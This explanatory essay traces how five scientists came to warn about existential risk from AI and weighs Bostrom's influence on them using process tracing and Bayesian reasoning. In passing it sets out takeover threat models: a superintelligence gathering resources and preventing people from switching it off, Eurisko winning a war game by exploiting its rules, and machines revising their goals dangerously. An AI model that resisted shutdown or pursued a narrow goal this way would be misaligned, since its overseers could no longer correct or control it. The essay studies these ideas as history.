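# How Russell, Hawking, Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI, and how far others influenced them

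## The five scientists, the early advocates and the dates

Five eminent scientists have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or take away its control over its future. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had done so by 2014. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to invent the methods behind today's AI, followed in 2023. A small circle of philosophers and self-taught writers had been making the same argument since about 2000. The best known is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The scientists might therefore seem to have got their fear from this circle, and above all from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

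The dates count against that supposition. In April 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), a short newspaper article warning that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history. A blogger had reposted it by 22 April, and Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a second version in The Independent, a British newspaper, on 1 May. Bostrom's book did not go on sale in Britain until 3 July, or in America until September, according to BillK (2014) in *Superintelligence*, a notice to a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The warning was therefore in print at least ten weeks before the book. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, wrote that physicists such as Hawking had "echoed" the book's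 warning. Hawking did repeat his warning after the book came out, so the verb is defensible, but it would lead a reader to think that Bostrom's book came first.

Still, the order of publication is weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligent machines in the 1990s, so anyone could have come across his argument long before his book was published. The four scientists also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the danger outside four non-profit institutes, one of which was Bostrom's, so they plainly knew of the advocates. It is harder to say how much the advocates influenced them.

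### Who the five are

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Carnegie Council (2020) dates its first edition to 1995. According to the textbook's website, cited in Time's profile of Russell, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries used it. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. He was the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021).

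Hawking, who died in 2018, worked on gravity and cosmology at Cambridge, and *A Brief History of Time* had made him perhaps the most famous scientist alive. Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was known for his work in cosmology. Neither had a research record in AI when the joint article appeared. Their names attracted readers, but Russell was the only one of the four with specialist knowledge of what machines might soon do.

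Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, showed in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word, the principle behind modern chatbots. Lovely introduced him in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"* as the second most cited living scientist.

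### What they came to fear

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 journal article. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry that a superintelligence could pose an existential risk rests on the claim that if people build machines more capable than themselves, they will find those machines hard to control or hard to give the right goals (the "control claim").

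The difficulty with goals predates powerful AI. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches. Its goal was to win, which did not require anyone to survive. As Khatchadourian tells it, the program fielded thousands of small immobile ships, most of them expendable, and easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament. The opponents demanded new rules. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

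This is funny in a game, but Bostrom asks what would happen if a system with an equally narrow goal had abilities far beyond ours and access to the internet. Such a system, he argues, would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. It would need no malice to do this. Hawking made the same point in his last book with the example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but drowns an anthill by flooding a valley for a hydroelectric scheme.

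The control claim doesn't include a date, so a person can accept it without worrying if he thinks the machines in question are a century away. His estimate of when they will arrive, his timing belief, is separate, and he can change it without hearing any new argument about control. Bengio says in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was once in this position. He had followed the argument about control in 2019 but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In 2023 he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. When a scientist "comes to fear AI", it therefore matters which of the two beliefs changed, because the early advocates may have influenced one while the machines themselves influenced the other.

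### The early advocates and their forerunners

Bostrom, a Swede trained in philosophy, physics and mathematics, came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform the human condition with technology. In 1996 he joined an online discussion group run from California by the Extropy Institute, where members were mostly enthusiastic about the prospect of superintelligent machines. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the technology millionaire James Martin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who had belonged to the same group, coined the term "friendly AI" for a machine with goals that are safe for people. He set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In the following sections, "the early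 advocates" refers mainly to these two men and their institutes.

Two other bodies came later and had closer ties to established science. The astrophysicist Martin Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has ties to MIT, in 2014. The joint article was therefore recommending an institute that one of its own writers had just helped to create. Tegmark was already an advocate in his own right by the spring of 2014, so whatever converted him must have come earlier.

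The worry predates the advocates. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, argued in 1951 that machines would probably become more intelligent than their makers, and that people should then expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, held that a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, reasoned in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

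Khatchadourian judged that *Superintelligence* was never meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of existing ideas. This makes Bostrom's influence harder to trace, because a scientist whose warning resembles Bostrom's may have read Bostrom or Good. In their 2014 article in The Independent, the four scientists credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They mentioned Bostrom's institute but did not name Bostrom.

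### The dates

The table below lists each man's first documented contact with the early advocates or their arguments (by reading, conversation, membership or a student), the first dated statement in which he publicly treated AI as an existential danger, and the occasion or reason he gave. The dates are the earliest known, so earlier evidence may turn up.

| Scientist | First known exposure | First public voicing | Occasion or reason he gave |
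|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | By May 2014, as adviser to the Cambridge centre | September 2001, magazine interview | Computers double their speed and memory every 18 months |
| Tegmark | 2005, paper with Bostrom (on other dangers than AI) | By April 2014, joint article | Recent progress in AI; the film *Transcendence* |
| Russell | By 2010, Yudkowsky's work discussed in his textbook | By April 2014, joint article | The same |
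| Hinton | 2015, conversation with Bostrom | Spring 2023, on leaving Google | The advantages of digital machines over brains, by Bengio's account |
| Bengio | About 2013, through a student | March 2023, open letter | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

Hawking's row is the surprising one. On 1 September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* published an interview in which he warned about intelligent computers, and AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (2001) brought it to the English-speaking press. By then his words had been translated from English into German and back. Two weeks later, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) printed the original English, which Hawking had supplied: "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." The press had overstated the role of genetic engineering in his remedy and understated that of links between brains and computers,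 but his warning about the danger was almost the same in both versions.

Hawking gave this answer a year before Bostrom's article on existential risk and nearly thirteen years before the first record of him among the advocates. That record is a notice of 6 May 2014 in which the University of Cambridge (2014) listed him, Tegmark and Russell as members of the Cambridge centre's advisory board. But the earlier answer was a single reply to a magazine, *Focus*, which had asked him what species might succeed mankind. If only sustained advocacy counts, Hawking dates to 2014, along with Tegmark and Russell.

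Tegmark was in contact with Bostrom early on, but this is little evidence of how he came to fear AI. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) dealt with physical disasters such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. It does cite Bostrom's 2002 article, so Tegmark had encountered at least the general idea of existential risk nine years before he wrote about AI. The evidence of Russell's contact is a passage in the third edition of a textbook he wrote with one co-author. The passage shows acquaintance with an argument, but not what either author thought of it.

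Hinton's date was hard to decide. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Khatchadourian heard Hinton tell Bostrom that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to the control claim. But the harm he predicted was that governments would use AI to terrorise people, and he expected no human-level system before 2070. A looser rule would date him to 2015, still eight years before he left Google and made the danger his public cause. The reason in his row comes from Bengio's summary of a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023. According to the summary, digital machines calculate exactly and pass knowledge to one another far faster than people can, so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would end up superhuman.

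Sources differ by two months on when Bengio began warning about AI. Lovely dates his and Hinton's first warnings to May 2023, when their names headed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Time's profile of Bengio also gave May at first, but the magazine later corrected this to March. That fits his own account of signing the open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes a statement of 5 April 2023 that also helps date his change of mind. In it, Bengio said he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. By April 2023 he had known of the argument for about ten years.

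Russell, Hawking and Tegmark became public advocates of AI safety in the 2010s. Hinton and Bengio encountered the arguments about AI risk in that decade too, but carried on with their research. They became public advocates in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Why the answer matters

Who influenced whom matters partly because it affects how much credit the early advocates deserve. If Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few small institutes persuaded the leading textbook author in AI and, indirectly, two winners of the Turing Award, then a handful of people working on a problem that most experts thought remote or silly achieved a great deal. If ChatGPT would have alarmed Hinton and Bengio anyway, the advocates deserve less credit, at least for those two. Critics also care where the fear came from. The technologist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the debate was really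 about religion, with people turning to metaphysics to cope with being human. That charge is easier to make against a belief that came from a transhumanist mailing list than against one that deep-learning researchers formed while watching their own methods succeed.

The other part is evidence. People cite the five names together because five experts seem to count for more than one, and they do if each reached his view separately. For illustration, if one independent expert's warning should double a listener's odds that the danger is real, five should multiply the odds by 32. If all five men are repeating one argument that they took on trust from one source, the multiplier should be close to 2. The right figure must lie somewhere between, because a specialist who examines another person's argument and accepts it adds a check of his own. Russell's agreement with the control claim is therefore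 some evidence for it, even if he first came across it in Yudkowsky's work.

There are links among the five. Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and says it made him more aware of the risk. He told Time that he and Hinton had come to much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". That may well be true, but both had been watching the same chatbots. The list of five also includes only people who raised the alarm. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has rejected their conclusion, and any count of expert opinion has to include him too.

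## How to tell influence from independent reasoning

Whether Bostrom's arguments changed a particular scientist's mind is hard to test. Nobody can rerun Hinton's career without Bostrom in it, and five people are too few for statistics. Political scientists have turned the way historians and detectives explain single events into a method called process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as a systematic search through diagnostic evidence, guided by explicit hypotheses. Applying it to a scientist's change of mind takes six steps.

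### Steps 1 and 2: split the concern and date its parts

A scientist's public concern about AI has four parts. He accepts the control claim, believes the danger falls within a period he cares about, gives the matter priority over other things he could work on, and says so in public.

Each part can have a different cause. An argument may have persuaded him of the control claim, while a new machine may have shortened his timing belief. The priority he gives the subject may depend on whether a respected colleague takes it seriously, or on whether there is money for research. A question from a magazine may be enough to prompt a public warning, as with Hawking in 2001, and so may a resignation, as with Hinton in 2023. Advocates who circulate an open letter can therefore prompt a scientist's first public warning without changing his beliefs.

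Each part then needs its own date, taken from documents of the time such as letters, recorded talks, lecture notes and successive editions of a textbook. A document in which a person states a belief gives only the latest date he could have adopted it, since he may have held it for years. The earliest date has to come from a document in which he denies the belief or plainly lacks it. For example, Hinton said in 2015 that he expected no human-level system before 2070, so his belief about timing changed after that. The closer together the two dates are, the fewer possible causes there are for the change. Silence is weaker evidence than a denial, because he may not have been asked.

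Collier likewise advises researchers to describe the situation well at a series of moments before explaining how it changed between them, and suggests starting with a timeline. A person's later statements about his earlier views also belong on the timeline, but under the date he made them.

### Step 3: list the exposures

A list of the scientist's known exposures to the early advocates' arguments goes next to the dated beliefs. An exposure that came after a change in belief cannot have caused it. One that came before might have, but showing that it did requires evidence connecting the two, not just their dates. It helps to look at people who had the same exposure and did not change. If forty researchers heard the same talk and one of them became alarmed a year later, the talk may have contributed, but something else must explain why only he changed his mind.

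The list will also have gaps, because most conversation between scientists leaves no trace and an argument can reach a scientist through someone who never mentions its source. The lack of a known contact therefore doesn't prove that there was none, though it is stronger evidence the more thoroughly someone has searched. A missing contact is more likely if the scientist sits on a board with an advocate, thanks one in an acknowledgement, shares a doctoral student with one, or uses a term that only the advocates used at the time.

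### Step 4: compare wording, examples and citations

Two people can both conclude that clever machines might escape control without one copying the other. Turing had reached that conclusion by 1951. Agreement on arbitrary details is better evidence of influence. Scholars of manuscripts show that one scribe copied another by the mistakes they share, because scribes working separately would seldom make the same ones. Similarly, many people could think of a machine with a foolish goal, but few would independently choose the example in the early advocates' writings, a machine that has the goal of making paper clips and turns the planet into them.

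A borrowed example may show only where a writer found an illustration for something he already believed. If he made the argument in his own terms before he encountered the source, and used the paper-clip example only afterwards, he probably borrowed the example and not the belief. Citations can also mislead, because authors may cite a work that didn't influence them out of courtesy, or leave out one that did because they think it will put readers off. A writer who credits Good, as Hawking and his co-authors did in 2014, may have learned of Good from Bostrom, or may have read Good decades earlier.

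Collier, following the political scientist James Mahoney, suggests also looking for a suspected cause's side effects, which Mahoney calls auxiliary outcomes. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer plans to injure a horse with a surgical knife. Holmes learns that some sheep have gone lame. The sheep played no part in the death he is investigating, but they support his account of the trainer's plan because the trainer would have needed something to practise on. A book that changed a man's mind about AI should also have had side effects. For example, he might have set it for his students or begun to worry about other dangers it discusses.

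### Step 5: weigh the person's own explanation

A scientist who is asked why he changed his mind may give the wrong reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered evidence that people answer such questions readily and often wrongly. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers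 by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 is closer to the case of a thinker with a new idea. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. "It just dawned on me," one of them said. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be a useless hint. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped them and that the useful one had not. So a scientist who says he worked something out alone may have forgotten a hint, and he may credit a famous book when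 something else influenced him.

The most worrying result for a biographer comes from an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), which Nisbett and Wilson also describe. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, the experimenters put them in groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student secretly assigned to argue the other side. He persuaded most of the students who had favoured busing to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinions, and said they would check the answers. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their minds.

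Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were almost exactly right about the effects on judgements of the applicant's intelligence, but the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects on judgements of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible she was.

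The theory implies that people can be right about their reasons when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. It also implies that their reports should become less accurate and more conventional with time, and that people will look for a large cause to explain a large effect. Someone who began to change their mind after a remark over lunch could easily credit a celebrated book or a startling chatbot ten years later.

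These findings have limits. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the results could reflect cues about what the experimenters wanted to hear. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, the stocking study tested whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That distinction may defend introspection, but it is little help to a biographer, who wants to know the cause.

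The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those calculated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they were not just guessing as an observer would.

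These people were reporting on something they had just done, with the relevant features in front of them. A scientist looking back on a decade is more like Goethals and Reckman's students. He can probably say which considerations matter to him now, but he is less reliable about where they came from. So it is more useful to ask him when he read a book, whom he met and what he said to them, because it may be possible to check his answers against other people's papers. An early, halting account deserves more trust than a polished one. The signs of polish are that an anecdote recurs in the same words across interviews, becomes more dramatic over time, and has no version from the time of the events.

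### Step 6: ask what would have happened without the influence

Two people's views are causally independent if neither view helped, directly or indirectly, to produce the other. A person's view is counterfactually robust to the extent that they would have reached it at about the same time without a given influence. Suppose a book persuades a man in June, but a demonstration of a new machine would otherwise have persuaded him in July. His view is not causally independent of the author's, but it is highly robust, because without the book he would have reached it only a month later. A historian explaining how he came to his view has to mention the book, but a donor judging what the author achieved should count only the month by which the book brought his change of mind forward.

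If the author did not influence the man, even indirectly, then removing the author would not change the man's view, so the view is robust to the author's absence. But a man who would have reached the same view anyway may still have been influenced. We also need to specify what "about the same time" means. If the demonstration had an 80% chance of persuading him within a year, his view is 80% robust over that year, though it may be much less robust over a month.

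Overdetermination occurs when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the effect. Suppose the man finishes the book on the day he sees the demonstration, and each convinces him. He would still have changed his mind without one of them, so asking "would he have believed it without this?" about each in turn wrongly rules out both. The remedy is to imagine both gone. In other cases, neither cause is enough alone. If a book convinced a man of the control claim and a chatbot made him expect advanced AI sooner, he might have stayed calm if either had been missing. The whole change then depends on each cause, so shares of credit need not add up to 100%.

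A common cause is one event that moves several people who did not persuade each other. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that when two people are mystified to find themselves humming the same tune at the same moment, something around them may have set off the same train of thought in both. The release of ChatGPT could similarly have moved scientists who never discussed it with each other. Their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had repeated the other's view, but weaker than if each had reached it from different evidence. Two people who read the same thermometer guard against a misreading, but both will be wrong if the thermometer is faulty.

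### How much a piece of evidence proves

The evidence from these steps varies greatly in strength. Collier sorts it with four tests that originated with the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The examples in the table are for the hypothesis that a particular book persuaded a particular man.

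| Test | If he passes | If he fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The hypothesis survives | The hypothesis is dead | He had met the book's argument before he changed his mind |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | Little changes | In a letter written that week he says that the book has changed his mind |
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | He went to a conference where the book's author spoke |
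| Doubly decisive | The hypothesis is confirmed and its rivals are dead | The hypothesis is dead | In a diary that covers all his reading and thinking, he traces the change to the book alone |

Few people keep such diaries, and doubly decisive evidence is rare in any field. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes has to combine weaker evidence. The trainer is dead, his skull shattered, and one suspect is a stranger who had been loitering near the stable. But only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for the stable boy to be drugged with opium hidden in a curry, so the stranger fails a hoop test. The trainer cannot have struck such a blow himself. That leaves the horse, and several straws in the wind also point to it. Elimination works here because the list of suspects is complete, but a list of possible influences on a change of mind seldom is, since the person may have forgotten a conversation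 that mattered.

The strength of a test also depends on the assumptions behind it. The stranger's apparent timidity clears him of the savage killing if one assumes that timid men never kill, but counts only slightly in his favour if one assumes that they seldom do. Collier pointed out in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, a book and a demonstration may both have contributed to a person's fear of AI.

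Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think that the classification is unnecessary, because evidence differs in degree and not in type. They ask how probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, and how probable it would be if a rival were true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

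odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An explanation has to be tested against a specific rival, because the same evidence can count strongly against one rival and weakly against another. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. A case from Chile shows how large the difference can be. In 2005 the right-wing opposition there accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that it had defended several times before. Fairfield attributed this to the president's public challenge to the right on inequality during an election campaign. She and Charman estimated that the earlier refusals were 1,000 times more likely if this explanation was true than if Chile's consensual institutions had produced the agreement, since those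 institutions had not changed. But the refusals were only about twice as likely as they would be if the right had agreed because its wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. Similarly, "he reasoned alone" has to be compared separately with "a student told him" and with "ChatGPT alarmed him".

### A worked example

Lund, an invented computer scientist, warns about AI in a newspaper. Either she reached her view alone or the early advocates persuaded her. If we have no reason to favour either hypothesis, the odds start at 1:1.

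A search of her papers finds a lecture in which she gave the same warning two years before her first known contact with the advocates. Suppose the chance of finding such a lecture is 30% if she reasoned alone and 10% if they persuaded her, since an earlier contact may have gone unrecorded. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that she reasoned alone rise to 3:1, a probability of 75%. But her newspaper article uses two of the advocates' examples. Suppose the chance of this is 40% if she reasoned alone and picked up the examples later, and 80% if they persuaded her. The likelihood ratio is one half, so the odds fall to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%.

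The probabilities are guesses, and reasonable people will guess differently. The next table assumes even odds at the start and gives the chance that Lund reasoned alone for different pairs of ratios.

| | Examples a quarter as likely if she reasoned alone | Half as likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early lecture 1.5 times as likely if she reasoned alone** | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| **3 times as likely** | 43% | 60% | 75% |
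| **6 times as likely** | 60% | 75% | 86% |

A sceptic who thinks unrecorded contact is common will choose the top row, while someone who thinks everyone in the field used those examples will choose the right-hand column. The starting odds matter just as much. A reader who started at 1:4 against independent reasoning and accepted the ratios of 3 and one half would end at 27%.

Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every tenfold increase in the odds adds 10. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000:1, as decisive. The lecture provides about 5 decibels, and the two pieces of evidence together provide less than 2. They warn that when the evidence points both ways, small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer, and that putting numbers on vague judgements may only make them look precise. In their view, the method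 is more valuable for showing where people disagree. Two readers who disagree about Lund may find that they actually disagree about how often scientists talk without leaving a record, which they can investigate.

The easiest way to become overconfident is to count one source twice. Suppose a biography of Lund also says that she came to her view early. If we treat it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, or 82%. But if the biographer's only source was the same lecture, the odds should stay at 1.5:1. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant whose story matches an earlier newspaper report. He may have got it from the newspaper, so his story is less surprising once we know about the report, and it is weaker evidence. Several accounts may share a source if they repeat the same anecdotes, or even the same mistakes, and none cites anything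 older than the first account.

Lund's claim that she reasoned alone goes into the calculation in the same way, as evidence rather than established fact. If she would make it nine times in ten when it was true, and six times in ten when it was false and pride or a bad memory had misled her, the ratio is only 1.5. A claim that credits someone else usually deserves a higher ratio, because people have fewer reasons to make it falsely, though politeness to a colleague is one.

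The two pieces of evidence about Lund support opposite conclusions, so the list of hypotheses may be too short. Perhaps she reached the control claim alone and the advocates later persuaded her to speak out. The early lecture would then have a probability of 30%, the same as if she had reasoned alone throughout, and the borrowed examples a probability of 80%, the same as if the advocates had persuaded her of everything. Fairfield and Charman say that adding a hypothesis means starting again with new odds. If each of the three hypotheses starts with a one-in-three chance, the evidence brings the mixed account to 55%, purely independent reasoning to 27% and persuasion to 18%.

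## Stuart Russell: from a 1995 textbook question to public warning

Russell's views are easier to trace than those of the invented Lund, because he and Norvig have revised the same textbook every few years since 1995. Each edition shows what he was willing to print about the dangers of AI at the time.

### The textbook from 1995 to 2009

Around the time he moved to Berkeley in the 1980s, Russell read *Small World*, David Lodge's comic novel about literary academics. Its hero asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question confuses them, because they care more about intellectual combat than about being right. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how to keep control of AI, that he realized someone could ask the leaders of his own field a similar question, "What if you succeed?" They had always aimed to build human-level or superhuman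 machines, but had hardly considered what would happen if they did.

Russell and Norvig called the last section of their first edition "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell later described it as raising possible good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. That falls short of existential concern, since a person can wonder whether success would be good or bad without believing that the machines would be hard to control. The section came out five years before Yudkowsky set up his institute and a year before Bostrom joined the Extropy discussion group, so Russell didn't get the question from them. The textbook also includes the scene from Lodge, so Russell had already thought of it before he looked back in 2019.

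In the second edition, published in 2003, Russell and his co-author listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. But they reassured readers that robots would serve people rather than conquer them if the robots adopted their owners' goals and developed from existing designs in small steps. Russell was thus endorsing the view that ordinary good design would probably keep the machines safe.

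*Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the textbook, dates the third edition to 11 December 2009, while Russell dates it to 2010. By then the reassurance was gone. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a blog post by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, quotes much of what replaced it. Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to risks such as unemployment and a loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the end of the human race. They described three ways a machine could be dangerous. It might misjudge the state of the world; a missile-defence system, for example, might detect an attack that isn't happening and retaliate. It might have the wrong goal; a machine built to minimise human suffering could decide to kill everyone as soon as possible, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which Russell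 and Norvig considered the most serious danger and the only one unique to AI.

To explain this, they quoted Good on the ultraintelligent machine and discussed two works from 2008. One was a chapter by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, but also to expect that their designs would have flaws and that the machine would change. The other was *The Basic AI Drives* by Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves unless their makers counteract the tendency, so a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. Russell and Norvig repeated his warning that even a chess program could endanger society. They also cited a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program meant to prove a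 theorem might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers.

They also posed a dilemma of their own. If engineers in 1800 had permanently given a powerful machine the morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But if engineers let a machine revise its goals, it might notice that people feel free to kill insects because insects have primitive brains, and apply the same reasoning to people. Russell returned to this problem in Paris five years later.

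The early advocates could have influenced the rewriting, because both works from 2008 appeared between the reassuring edition and the worried one. Omohundro's paper also gave a reason, missing from the 2003 passage, why a machine with an innocent goal might become dangerous, so the citation is probably more than a courtesy. But Good and Minsky had made similar points decades earlier, and the authors described Yudkowsky's proposal in the language of economics, as "mechanism design" and "checks and balances". At least one reader who knew Yudkowsky's work could not tell where they had found that description. They seem to have absorbed the argument and put it in their own terms.

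The passage also had more than one writer. *Artificial Intelligence* lists eight contributing writers on its title page, including Nicholas Hay, who later read a draft of *Human Compatible*. Any of them may have brought in the citations. Norvig put his name to the same pages and discussed the same works, but he didn't become a campaigner. Those works may have helped persuade Russell that control was a problem, but something else must explain why he campaigned about it.

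### The turn of 2013

Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that the issue belonged in mainstream AI research and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't say what convinced him. He acknowledges that many people had already begun to take the danger seriously by 2010, most of them from outside the field.

That year he organised a panel on the impact of AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. In an October 2013 post, MIRI lists Anders Sandberg among the speakers. Sandberg had once belonged to the Extropy group, and Khatchadourian found him working at Bostrom's institute in 2015. He had also written a 2012 article with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong about confining a superintelligence to answering questions, and Russell cites it in *Human Compatible*. Russell therefore had personal contact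 with Bostrom's circle by October 2013. But he organised the panel himself, so the contact could be either a cause or a result of his interest.

Human Rights Watch, which was outside that circle, also influenced Russell. It emailed him in 2013, and Time dates his campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons from then. He keeps this worry separate from his fear of superintelligence. He told Carnegie Council that such weapons are dangerous because a few people could launch millions of them, and that they need not be intelligent. The email gave him no reason to accept the control claim, but it may have got him used to speaking in public about the harm his field could do.

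In November 2013 he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people with no scientific training. He chose it, he says, to try out his ideas in public for the first time. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

- everyone dies, for instance from an asteroid or a pandemic
- medicine conquers ageing and everyone lives forever
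- people invent faster-than-light travel
- a superior alien civilisation visits
- people invent superintelligent AI

He picked the last, because it could help people avoid catastrophe and achieve eternal life and space travel, if those are possible at all. He said success would be "the biggest event in human history ... and perhaps the last". The arrival of superintelligent AI would also resemble that of the aliens, except that it was much more likely and people had some say in it. If aliens announced they would land in thirty to fifty years, he said, there would be pandemonium, yet the prospect of superintelligent AI had produced almost no response.

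He reused that line in the joint article of April 2014. The talk would be his first public warning, five months before the article, but the evidence for it is his own account, written six years later. The film *Transcendence* was the occasion for the article, but it can't have changed his mind, because he had been making the argument since the autumn and saw the film only after its American release, on a detour through Boston. By May he was also on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, though the list of members doesn't show when he joined.

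### The idea on the Paris Metro

Russell spent part of this period on sabbatical in Paris, where he joined a choir. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article for which he gave an interview in 2022, describes him riding the Metro to a rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's Agnus Dei, a choral version of the Adagio for Strings. According to the article, it occurred to him that AI should serve the overall quality of human experience, because that is what matters. Nobody can write that down as a goal, so a machine that serves it must keep learning what people want and treat its understanding of this as incomplete.

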